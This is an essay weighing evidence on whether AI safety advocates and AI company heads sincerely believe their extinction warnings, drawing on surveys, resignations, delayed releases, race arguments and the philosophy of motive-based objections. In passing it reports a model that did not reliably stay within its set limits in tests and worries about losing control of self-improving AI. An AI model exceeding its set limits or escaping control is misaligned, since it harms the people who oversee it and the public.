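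The strongest case for speed comes, surprisingly, from Bostrom (2026). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is mortality, which superintelligence might cure or at least postpone for a very long time. Considering only people who already exist, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, a person can expect about 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if catastrophe is avoided. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent.

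This figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it is not a reason to build it this year instead of next year. That choice depends on how quickly the risk falls while people wait, as in the table. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) describes the best strategy for many settings of his models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

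A short pause at that stage makes sense if researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors. But the leading developer would have to stop just when it had most to gain from going on, with rivals close behind. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors should be willing to run larger risks than humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might then persuade them to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited, so even safety research may not always reduce the danger.

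The patient in Bostrom's comparison has presumably agreed to the operation. With superintelligence, a few companies would decide for everyone, including an 80-year-old who has little to lose and a parent of small children.

Bostrom does not present this as a complete answer. He writes in an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, but left this out because the text was growing too long. In a discussion of the paper on the website LessWrong, a reader predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration regardless. The mathematician Olle Häggström has already treated the paper as a case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing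 people whom Bostrom's models are about, and he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Thorstad's doubts

David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt philosopher who used to work at an Oxford institute with close ties to effective altruism, thinks the movement exaggerates the risk. His paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" questions whether an AI could improve itself faster and faster until it had left humans far behind. One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Chipmakers, for example, now need about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of their chips as they did in the early 1970s. Another is that a single slow step, such as building factories, can hold up all the others. METR's conclusion that AI's own work has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic is some evidence against his view, but a doubling is far less than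 the runaway improvement he doubts.

In another argument, Thorstad grants that the danger is large and asks what people would gain by reducing it. Suppose each century of human existence has the value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. If people removed this century's risk completely, they would add exactly *v*, the value of one century, to that expected value, however high *r* is, because their descendants would still face the same risk in every later century.

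The advocates can avoid this conclusion if most of the danger falls within the next few decades, so that a civilisation that survives the arrival of superintelligence will be almost safe afterwards. Many of them believe this, partly because a superintelligence under human control could protect people against other dangers. But their argument then depends on this extra, optimistic premise.

Thorstad's formula is a serious problem for Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, but it does not affect the calculation for people now alive, which ignores later centuries. His doubts about rapid self-improvement are relevant to that calculation, because they reduce the risk that a delay could remove. They also reduce the number of lives a delay would lose, since an AI that improves too slowly to kill everyone is unlikely to prevent most deaths soon.

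## Evidence on whether the advocates believe what they say

Many of the charges against the advocates accuse them of lying, or come close to it, though an argument for precaution can be sound even if the person making it is lying. The best-known defence is Scott Alexander's "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot", published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. Alexander calls the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

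### Warnings that came before the companies

The argument about timing is the easiest to check. Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI when he talked of "summoning the demon" in October 2014. That isn't quite right, because Musk had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, though he said he did it to keep an eye on the field. But Google had already bought DeepMind that January, and someone who wanted his AI shares to go up would hardly have suggested government oversight of AI when he gave that warning.

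When Altman gave his warning in February 2015, he added that he usually thought technology was over-regulated but that governments should regulate this one. However, OpenAI was founded only ten months later. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email was private until Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, so Altman was not trying to impress customers. But he was writing to a very rich man who was known to be frightened of AI, and Musk's complaint accuses him of preying on that fear. Altman's early statements are consistent both with real fear and with a skilled fundraiser's appeal to his donor's worries.

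Amodei's record is clearer, although taking part in the 2013 debate on superintelligence does not show that he endorsed the warning. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which deliberately avoided extreme scenarios and discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2017, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He was then an employee of OpenAI, a nonprofit with no shares to sell. He asks for much the same thing in his 2026 essays, though he now has a large financial stake. In the second of these essays, he recalls that he went into AI in 2014 to speed up medical research, and that the dangers later made him wonder whether to work in the field.

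These dates rule out the crudest charge, that the company heads invented the danger to sell a product. But someone who believed in the danger in 2015 may no longer believe in it in 2026. Altman's policy views have changed. He asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, told them in May 2025 that requiring government approval for AI releases would be "disastrous", and proposed limits on superintelligence in November 2026. He may have had the same fear throughout and changed his mind about the remedy, but he may also have been responding to the White House, which was hostile to regulation in 2025.

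### Experts with less to gain

Alexander also cites Hinton and Bengio as people with no AI company to promote. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though he says in the same paragraph that Hinton quit Google. He also quotes Bengio as having "regretted his life's work", but it was Hinton who expressed that regret, to the New York Times. Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost".

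Hinton later cited his departure from Google against Andrew Ng's charge. He was 75 when he left, so he was not giving up a career, and he gained a much larger audience. But nobody has suggested how he could make money from telling people that his own invention may kill them. Bengio started his nonprofit two years after his warnings.

Two famous men could be eccentrics, so the survey by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts matters more. They ran it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. 2,052 people replied (about 10 per cent), and 1,580 remained after the team removed those invited by mistake.

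The central question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Grace and colleagues also pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. A narrow majority, 51 per cent, put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Because the question also covers disempowerment, a respondent who answered 10 per cent may have been thinking mostly of a future in which people survive but are no longer in control.

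The numbers are too sensitive to wording to treat as measurements. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. If rewording a question can move a date by 56 years, the 10 per cent figure is unreliable too. This hardly matters for judging sincerity. A respondent can't raise a company's share price or become famous by ticking a high number, so the most likely reason for a worried answer is that the respondent is worried.

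The low response rate is a bigger problem, since worried people may be keener to answer. Selection of this sort can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a nearly identical question put to people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard. Their average answer was about 50 per cent, against 16 per cent in AI Impacts' survey of 2023. In a discussion of that survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, asked how large the bias could be and suggested as an example that worried researchers might be three times as likely to answer. The effect is simple to work out. If *k* is how many times likelier the worried are to reply, and 51 per cent of those who did reply are worried, the worried share of everyone invited is

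(0.51 / *k*) / (0.51 / *k* + 0.49).

If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest (*k* = 3), they would make up about 26 per cent of the field. For their share to fall below one in ten, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply. That seems unlikely, particularly as AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce this bias. So a large minority of the field is probably worried, even if the survey found a majority only because worried researchers replied more often.

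Other surveys look less favourable to the advocates. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), from the anonymous website Intelligibberish, takes its figure from a survey that *Nature* covered in April. This is apparently the larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4 per cent response rate according to AI Impacts. If the 3 per cent are people who named extinction as their main worry, the two results are compatible, because someone can put extinction at one in ten and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 fits this reading. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet most saw the main dangers in how people use AI.

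Grace and colleagues think their survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies publish less than they used to. That makes the survey a better test of Alexander's claim, which is about people outside those companies, but only indirect evidence about Altman and Amodei. If perhaps a quarter of AI researchers hold a belief, it would not be strange for two people who run AI companies to hold it too.

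Some of Alexander's independent experts are less independent than he suggests. He lists Christiano as someone who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom at 50 per cent. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies Christiano as a current member of OpenAI's board, and mentions that he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has given similar warnings. They may have reached their views separately, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

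### Resignations and forgone pay

Employees of AI companies have made several sacrifices that would be too great for someone who did not believe what they were saying.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, which according to Alexander could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on such agreements, and Kokotajlo kept the shares, but he could not have known that would happen when he refused. His refusal is very strong evidence that he believed what he said, because someone who only wanted to make a name as a critic of OpenAI had no clear reason in 2024 to think it would be worth $2 million.

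That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers. Several signed anonymously, which makes it harder to accuse them of seeking attention, but they also risked less than Kokotajlo did. The letter is mainly about whistleblower protection, which an employee might want without expecting AI to kill anyone.

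Alexander says that Jacob Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic. Coxon's own account to Axios is a little different. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six months before any shares vest. He therefore left two months before his first shares would have vested, and nobody has published the amount he gave up.

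He also still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A cynic could say that his warnings raise their value by making AI sound powerful. But in the same post he accused OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, and OpenAI has since faced investigations and calls for a halt, so this would have been a strange way to protect an investment. Nor is it evidence of greed that a firm sought interviews for him the next day, because even a planned resignation cost him shares, and if he had only wanted money, he could have waited two months and then hired the same firm.

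Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is frightened. It is very little evidence of misconduct by Anthropic, because he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he was afraid it would.

The reactions of Coxon's colleagues are interesting because they had not resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling shares to the public. Some may be excited that a product could be so powerful, but a stock-market adviser would be very unlikely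 to want the head of alignment to tell investors that there is no plan.

More employees spoke in filmed interviews released soon afterwards by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed,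 and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore don't show how common such fears are at the companies, only that some people have them and are willing to say so under their own names.

What the staff say in private would be better evidence still, because they have no public to impress. Coxon claims that senior people sound calmer in the press than among colleagues. In a post excerpted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". If this is true, they play down the danger in public, contrary to the theory that the companies exaggerate it for publicity. Coxon's claim has some support from The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in October 2026 where most people spoke on condition that they not be quoted by name. Pariser's *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026) describes fear and dread "bordering on panic" beneath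 a friendly surface. One leader of an AI laboratory said there that the break-in at Hugging Face had made him considerably more worried about losing control. But funders, politicians and journalists were also in the room, so this was not quite private.

### Delayed and shelved models

Companies can also give evidence that they believe their warnings by holding back something they could have sold. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model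 over safety concerns*, he called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, is a good corrective to the headlines about Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, in the document it had to file before selling shares. Meanwhile, it released products as usual, including new versions of its two best models ten days before the sale.

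The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing is therefore better evidence than the essay that the delay is real. It is less useful as evidence of the motive, because the stated reason is to protect the model from theft, and a company that thought the risk of extinction was nonsense would also want to protect its most valuable property.

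Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The critics have a point, because a signal that makes its sender richer isn't costly. But the blogger concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, and nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

The four-month delay of Mythos was a larger sacrifice. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive too, but Sacks's point about liability and wary customers could explain it without any fear of extinction. The same point could explain almost any delay for safety, so delays are weaker evidence than resignations. An employee who gives up shares loses money, and his employer does not earn it back for him by selling a more reliable product.

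Altman also gave up, or at least put off, a large stock-market listing for OpenAI. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that he called a listing in 2026 inadvisable, mainly because of concerns about safety, but acknowledges that OpenAI may have been planning to wait anyway.

### The companies that keep building

The most obvious evidence against the company heads is that they keep building the technology they say could kill everyone. In 2023, when the dangerous models were still some way off, Anthropic, the company that warns most, pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as those models got closer, and its new policy requires a pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record.

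Sacks meant his "go ahead" to Amodei and Altman as a test. In the post, which Townhall reproduced, he wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or a psychological operation for the election season.

The challenge is fair, but it can't provide the certainty Sacks promises. What a company head's decision to keep building tells us about his sincerity depends on what a sincere believer would do in his place. Suppose that a cynic would always continue, and that nine in ten sincere believers would too, because they think a worse company would otherwise take the lead. An observer who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Amodei was sincere should then lower that estimate only to 47 per cent. If half of sincere believers would stop, the estimate should fall to 33 per cent. Sacks can be certain only if he assumes that every sincere believer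 would stop. The companies couldn't easily prove their sincerity by stopping either, because Sacks gives selfish reasons for them to slow down in the same post and could attribute their decision to those.

The company heads answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone worse. Altman was already making this argument about Google in his May 2015 email, and Amodei makes it about authoritarian states. Coxon, who has no reason to flatter his former employer, confirms that people there believe it. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it well but assume that nobody else will act responsibly, so they think they have to do it themselves.

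The argument can be written down, which helps to show what it needs. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company gets to superintelligence first if it stays in the race. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival gets there first, *r* the risk if the careful company does, and *a* the extra risk that its presence creates by making everyone hurry. Staying in the race lowers the overall risk only if

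*q* × (*R* − *r*) > *a*.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if a rival wins and 15 per cent if the careful company wins, and the careful company has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Staying in then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, before counting the company's effect on the race. If that effect raises the risk by more than 2 points, the company should leave. Amodei would say that the effect may even lower the risk, because competitors copy Anthropic's better habits to recruit the same people, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His critics would say that the effect raises it a lot, and that Anthropic's success is one reason AI companies are moving so fast.

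So the argument has some substance, but anyone can satisfy it by choosing suitable numbers, and every company estimates its own *r*. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they thought they would be safer than Altman, and Musk founded xAI after complaining about OpenAI's safety. They can't all be safer than the average of their rivals, though each could sincerely believe that it is. Each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about.

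Alexander himself defends a version of the argument. In another essay, he opposes the demand that worried companies and employees "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the better companies to build dangerous AI with as long a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), replies that in practice this is the same as the plans of people who simply want their own side to win, because both amount to saying that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks a person needs a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone, and doubts that this is one. Irving, who takes the danger very seriously, told Reuters that the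 companies overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop.

The excuse has already been applied to a good deal, including the founding of three companies, a withdrawn pledge and a record share sale, but it has two implications that limit what it can justify. The first is that a company with a lead should use it up on safety, which observers can look for. By Amodei's account, Anthropic did so with Mythos, starting the same month it dropped the pledge. If Anthropic were ever clearly ahead and did not slow down, its behaviour would contradict its argument. The second is that at some level of danger even a careful company should give up. Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", but this promise depends on his changing his mind, and outsiders cannot tell when he should.

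Buterin and Irving may well be right that the argument is bad, but a bad argument is not evidence of fraud, since many people sincerely believe things that allow them to keep their jobs.

### How stupid the plot would be

Alexander's remaining argument is that a plot to boost the companies by predicting extinction would be too foolish to be real. Events give this some support. In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi, listed the results: in a poll, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development; the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI; a group of lawyers had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack; and a senator asked at a hearing whether Congress should make self-improving AI illegal. A company that wanted rules to keep out startups could have asked for them with much less trouble by talking about fraud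 or hackers.

But this argument proves less than the other two. Several of these problems came from the break-in at Hugging Face, not from anything the company heads said. Two months later investors gave Anthropic $81 billion, so the warnings can't have been ruinous. Executives also make foolish decisions fairly often. The argument counts against a secret plan among rival companies, which few serious critics allege, but not against the suspicion that each company has got used to talking in a way that suits it.

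### Sincere belief that happens to pay

Most people who have looked closely at the company heads, including some who dislike them, think they believe what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writes that after many years of listening to corporate nonsense, he thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* concedes that most "doomers" are sincere but calls Anthropic's doctrine a "commercially useful version" of theirs. These are opinions, and a good liar could fool a journalist, but they suggest that the serious disagreement is about cases that are neither fully honest nor outright fraud.

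One possibility is that the advocates are deceiving themselves. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball says he thinks the technology companies spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He reads their warning as a boast, since only a genius could make something so dangerous. This could be true of some founders, but it is less convincing for the academics in AI Impacts' survey, many of whom work on rather ordinary problems and would be claiming credit for technology that someone else built.

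Self-deception usually produces the most convenient belief. For someone who earns his living by building AI, that would be the belief that AI is safe, which LeCun holds. The next most convenient would be that AI is dangerous but his own company can handle it. thezvi makes a similar point about Amodei's second essay. He observes that Amodei has to believe careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. So if Amodei is deceiving himself, it is most likely about whether AI can be built safely. Readers who discount what he says because of his shares have more reason to discount that claim than his warning.

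Status is also a reward, though financial records don't show it. Coxon is 27, and his post has had more than 115 million views. Hinton and Bengio, already famous among computer scientists, became famous among the general public. A person can want attention and still be frightened, but wanting it could lead them to choose the more dramatic of two estimates, or to say in public what they only half believe. Survey respondents don't have that temptation, and their median estimate is 10 per cent, whereas Kokotajlo says about 80 per cent and Christiano once said 50. The gap might reflect a taste for drama, or it might equally arise because the people who think the danger is greatest are the ones who give up their jobs to talk about it.

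The early dates that advocates now give are some evidence against this kind of showmanship. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government, and Kokotajlo as expecting an explosion in AI's abilities in 2027. Most people in the field expect the worst dangers a few years later. A person who cared mainly about his reputation or his next grant would do better to choose a distant date, because nobody could prove him wrong while it mattered. Sincere prophets have often given early dates for the end of the world, and so far they have been wrong.

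The last possibility is that the belief is sincere but also profitable, and that we hear so much of it because it is profitable. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* grants that there are many true believers, but argues that their vision became standard in the industry because it was convenient for the companies. This is more plausible than a plot because it doesn't require anyone to lie. A company's employees have many different worries, and its managers only have to decide which to encourage.

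There is a little evidence that AI companies decide whether their employees speak publicly about the risks. Phuong, who has no illusions about her employer, is unusual among current staff, since most of the people Palisade interviewed had already left their companies. Zvi says that current employees hold back mainly because of cultural pressure, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as proof that the warnings are not marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would let its employees talk. But a company that used the warnings as marketing would also have a reason to keep employees quiet, since it would prefer one essay by its chief executive that describes a danger and then a solution to a dozen interviews with researchers who describe only the danger.

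## What a motive shows about the truth of a warning

If a leaked email proved that Amodei warned about AI only to raise Anthropic's share price, he would be disgraced, but AI would be as dangerous as before. Critics who think they have found a motive often write as if they had also disproved the danger. Some defenders make the opposite mistake and argue as if a sincere person must be right.

### The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem

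Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects the fallacy with Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how someone comes to hold an idea and how people justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists could test the structure, and it was correct.

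C. S. Lewis made fun of the same mistake in the 1940s. His imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father defend a theorem about triangles and his mother reply that he believes it only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent and can just assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he became so silly. Lewis objected that one has to show a person is wrong before explaining why.

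An ad hominem is an argument against the person instead of the claim. Philosophers use "circumstantial ad hominem" for two kinds of attack, and the heads of AI companies face both. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it for the charge that self-interest, not good evidence, supports someone's position. Its example is a factory owner's study which finds that his pollution is within the law. The study is self-serving, but it could still be sound. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) uses it for the charge that people act against what they say, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. If the child answers "You smoke yourself", that is a fair reason to doubt the parent's sincerity, but it doesn't show that smoking is safe. Critics of Amodei make the first kind of attack when they mention his shares, and the second when they ask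 why he is still building AI.

Walton doesn't think attacks on a speaker's motives are always fallacious. He suggests asking whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility. Bengio's claim that nobody knows how to make an AGI behave as intended barely depends on it, because anyone could refute the claim by supplying a method. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent depends on it much more, because there is little to examine except his judgment. Walton also asks what the critic concludes from the attack. It may be reasonable to conclude that the speaker's credibility is in doubt, but it doesn't follow that the claim is false.

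Some people are open to attack whatever they say. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine Wilma, a coal company director, discussing acid rain. Critics can call her biased if she says the problem is exaggerated, and a hypocrite if she says it is serious, because her company contributes to it. They can likewise accuse an AI executive of protecting his sales if he calls AI safe, and tell him to stop building it if he calls it dangerous. Krabbe and Walton think the attack obliges Wilma to answer rather than to keep quiet, and that she can answer by citing an independent agency's investigation.

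### Relying on people one cannot check

Most voters and legislators cannot judge a technical claim about how a model behaves in training, so they have to decide which experts to believe. If they could check the arguments themselves, the experts' motives would matter much less.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their past record. He thinks interests are legitimate evidence. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other deserves more trust. An interest can also distort a sincere person's opinion.

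He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, someone who knows only who paid is right to discount a company's favourable report and should take its unfavourable one very seriously.

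Goldman also describes a possibility very close to the fundraising charge, that a whole field might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its chances of funding. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, but he adds that they would also find it hard to judge the accusation when it comes from rival experts. Andrew Ng and LeCun are such rivals.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished objections that give a reason to think a claim is false from those that only break the link between the claim and its evidence. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If you then learn that a red light is shining on it, you lose that reason, but the object may still be red. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) applies this distinction to expert opinion. In the same way, a motive to warn undermines the expert's word as a reason to believe the warning, but the warning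 may still be true.

### How much a motive takes away

Suppose that, before any expert speaks, there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious. Experts with nothing to gain would warn 90 per cent of the time if it is serious and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be serious in 100, and the experts would warn in 90 of those. They would also warn, wrongly, in 90 of the other 900. Half of the warnings would be right, so a warning raises the chance of serious danger from 10 to 50 per cent.

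Now suppose self-interest makes them warn in 60 per cent of the cases where there is no serious danger. They would give 540 false warnings along with the 90 true ones, and a warning would raise the chance of serious danger only to about 14 per cent. The table adds two cases.

| The expert | Warnings in 100 dangerous situations | Warnings in 900 safe situations | Chance of danger after a warning |
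|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Gains by warning | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Warns whatever the truth is | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 45 | 9 | 83% |

Even if an expert always warns, the warning leaves the chance of danger at 10 per cent, where it started. A motive can therefore at most make a warning worthless as evidence. A warning would lower the chance of danger only if experts warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, and greed doesn't make them do that.

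The last row shows why lawyers value admissions against interest. An expert who would lose money by giving a warning will often keep quiet about a real danger, but he will rarely raise a false alarm for gain.

All these figures are invented, and the quarrel over motives is largely about what should replace the 60 per cent. Evidence of sincerity, such as resigning from a well-paid job, lowers that figure because it makes deliberate false warnings less likely. But it can't bring the figure down to 10 per cent, since sincere people also misjudge things in ways that suit them, and believing in a danger doesn't make someone good at estimating it.

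The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of serious danger would raise that to 60 per cent after the self-interested warning and 90 per cent after the disinterested one. No amount of information about Anthropic's finances would help that person judge whether 50 per cent was a sensible starting estimate.

### When many experts agree

If a second expert with nothing to gain looked into the matter separately and gave the same warning, the chance that it is true would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. If he only repeated the first expert's warning, the chance would stay at 50.

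Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement with the first adds support for a claim if, and only if, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The table starts with the claim at 50 per cent probability after the first expert's warning.

| The second expert | Agrees if the danger is serious | Agrees if it is not | Chance after both warnings |
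|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates separately | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Has the same employer or funder, but thinks for himself to some extent | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Goes along with the first 80 per cent of the time, true or not | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Repeats whatever the first says | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Two employees of Anthropic who hold the same shares and hear the same arguments probably belong in the second row, because their shared interest can lead both into the same mistake even if neither copies the other. The same goes for two partners in a venture capital firm who both think the danger is nonsense. The academics in AI Impacts' survey have many different employers and filled in the questionnaire separately, so their agreement is stronger evidence, although many of them have presumably read the same books. Agreement among people who sign an open letter is much weaker evidence. Everyone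 who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence was responding to the same text, and probably few of them investigated the question themselves.

A small group of independent experts may deserve more weight than a large group who depend on one another. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about followers does not always hold. It seems to fail, for example, when followers choose their leader well. If thirty heart specialists all defer to one colleague about a rare disease, their deference gives patients some evidence of the colleague's expertise. Computer scientists who defer to Hinton may provide similar evidence about him, though they are better judges of his work on neural networks than of his forecasts about extinction.

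### What the sceptics have to gain

Self-interest also weakens an expert's reassurance as evidence. Suppose the chance of serious danger again starts at 10 per cent. If a disinterested expert who is right as often as the one above says there is nothing to worry about, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If self-interest would lead the expert to say so 60 per cent of the time even when the danger is real, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent.

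Several of the best-known sceptics have interests of this kind:

- **Yann LeCun** has his own AI company, which gives him a more direct interest in his claim that language models are a dead end than in his claim that AI won't kill us.
- **Marc Andreessen** joined Facebook's board in 2008. His firm led a large investment in the French AI company Mistral in 2023, and in 2024 it put money into Musk's xAI and into Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. The founders of the last two have both warned about superintelligence, so he can also make money from people he disagrees with.
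- **David Sacks** co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he had kept, personally or through the firm, at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI while advising the president on it. Sacks rejected the article's suggestion of a conflict of interest.
- **Jensen Huang's** Nvidia took about $115 billion of its $130 billion in revenue from data centres in the year to January 2025. It would lose sales almost at once if its customers stopped training larger models. At that year's rate it took in $2.5 billion, the generous estimate of the world's spending on AI safety for 2026, about once a week.

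None of this makes the four men wrong, and a critic who says it does is making Bulver's mistake. But someone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares has to discount Huang's reassurances by at least as much. Sceptics would do better to cite academics such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Thorstad, who have reputations to protect, as Hinton and Bengio do, but no AI company.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, studied sceptics' motives in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), before most of this money was at stake. He found that people sometimes used doubt about superintelligence for political purposes, but far less than they used doubt about climate change, and that technology companies showed only hints of doing so. Because his institute studies catastrophes, he had some interest in making the sceptics look bad, so this mild finding is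 fairly credible.

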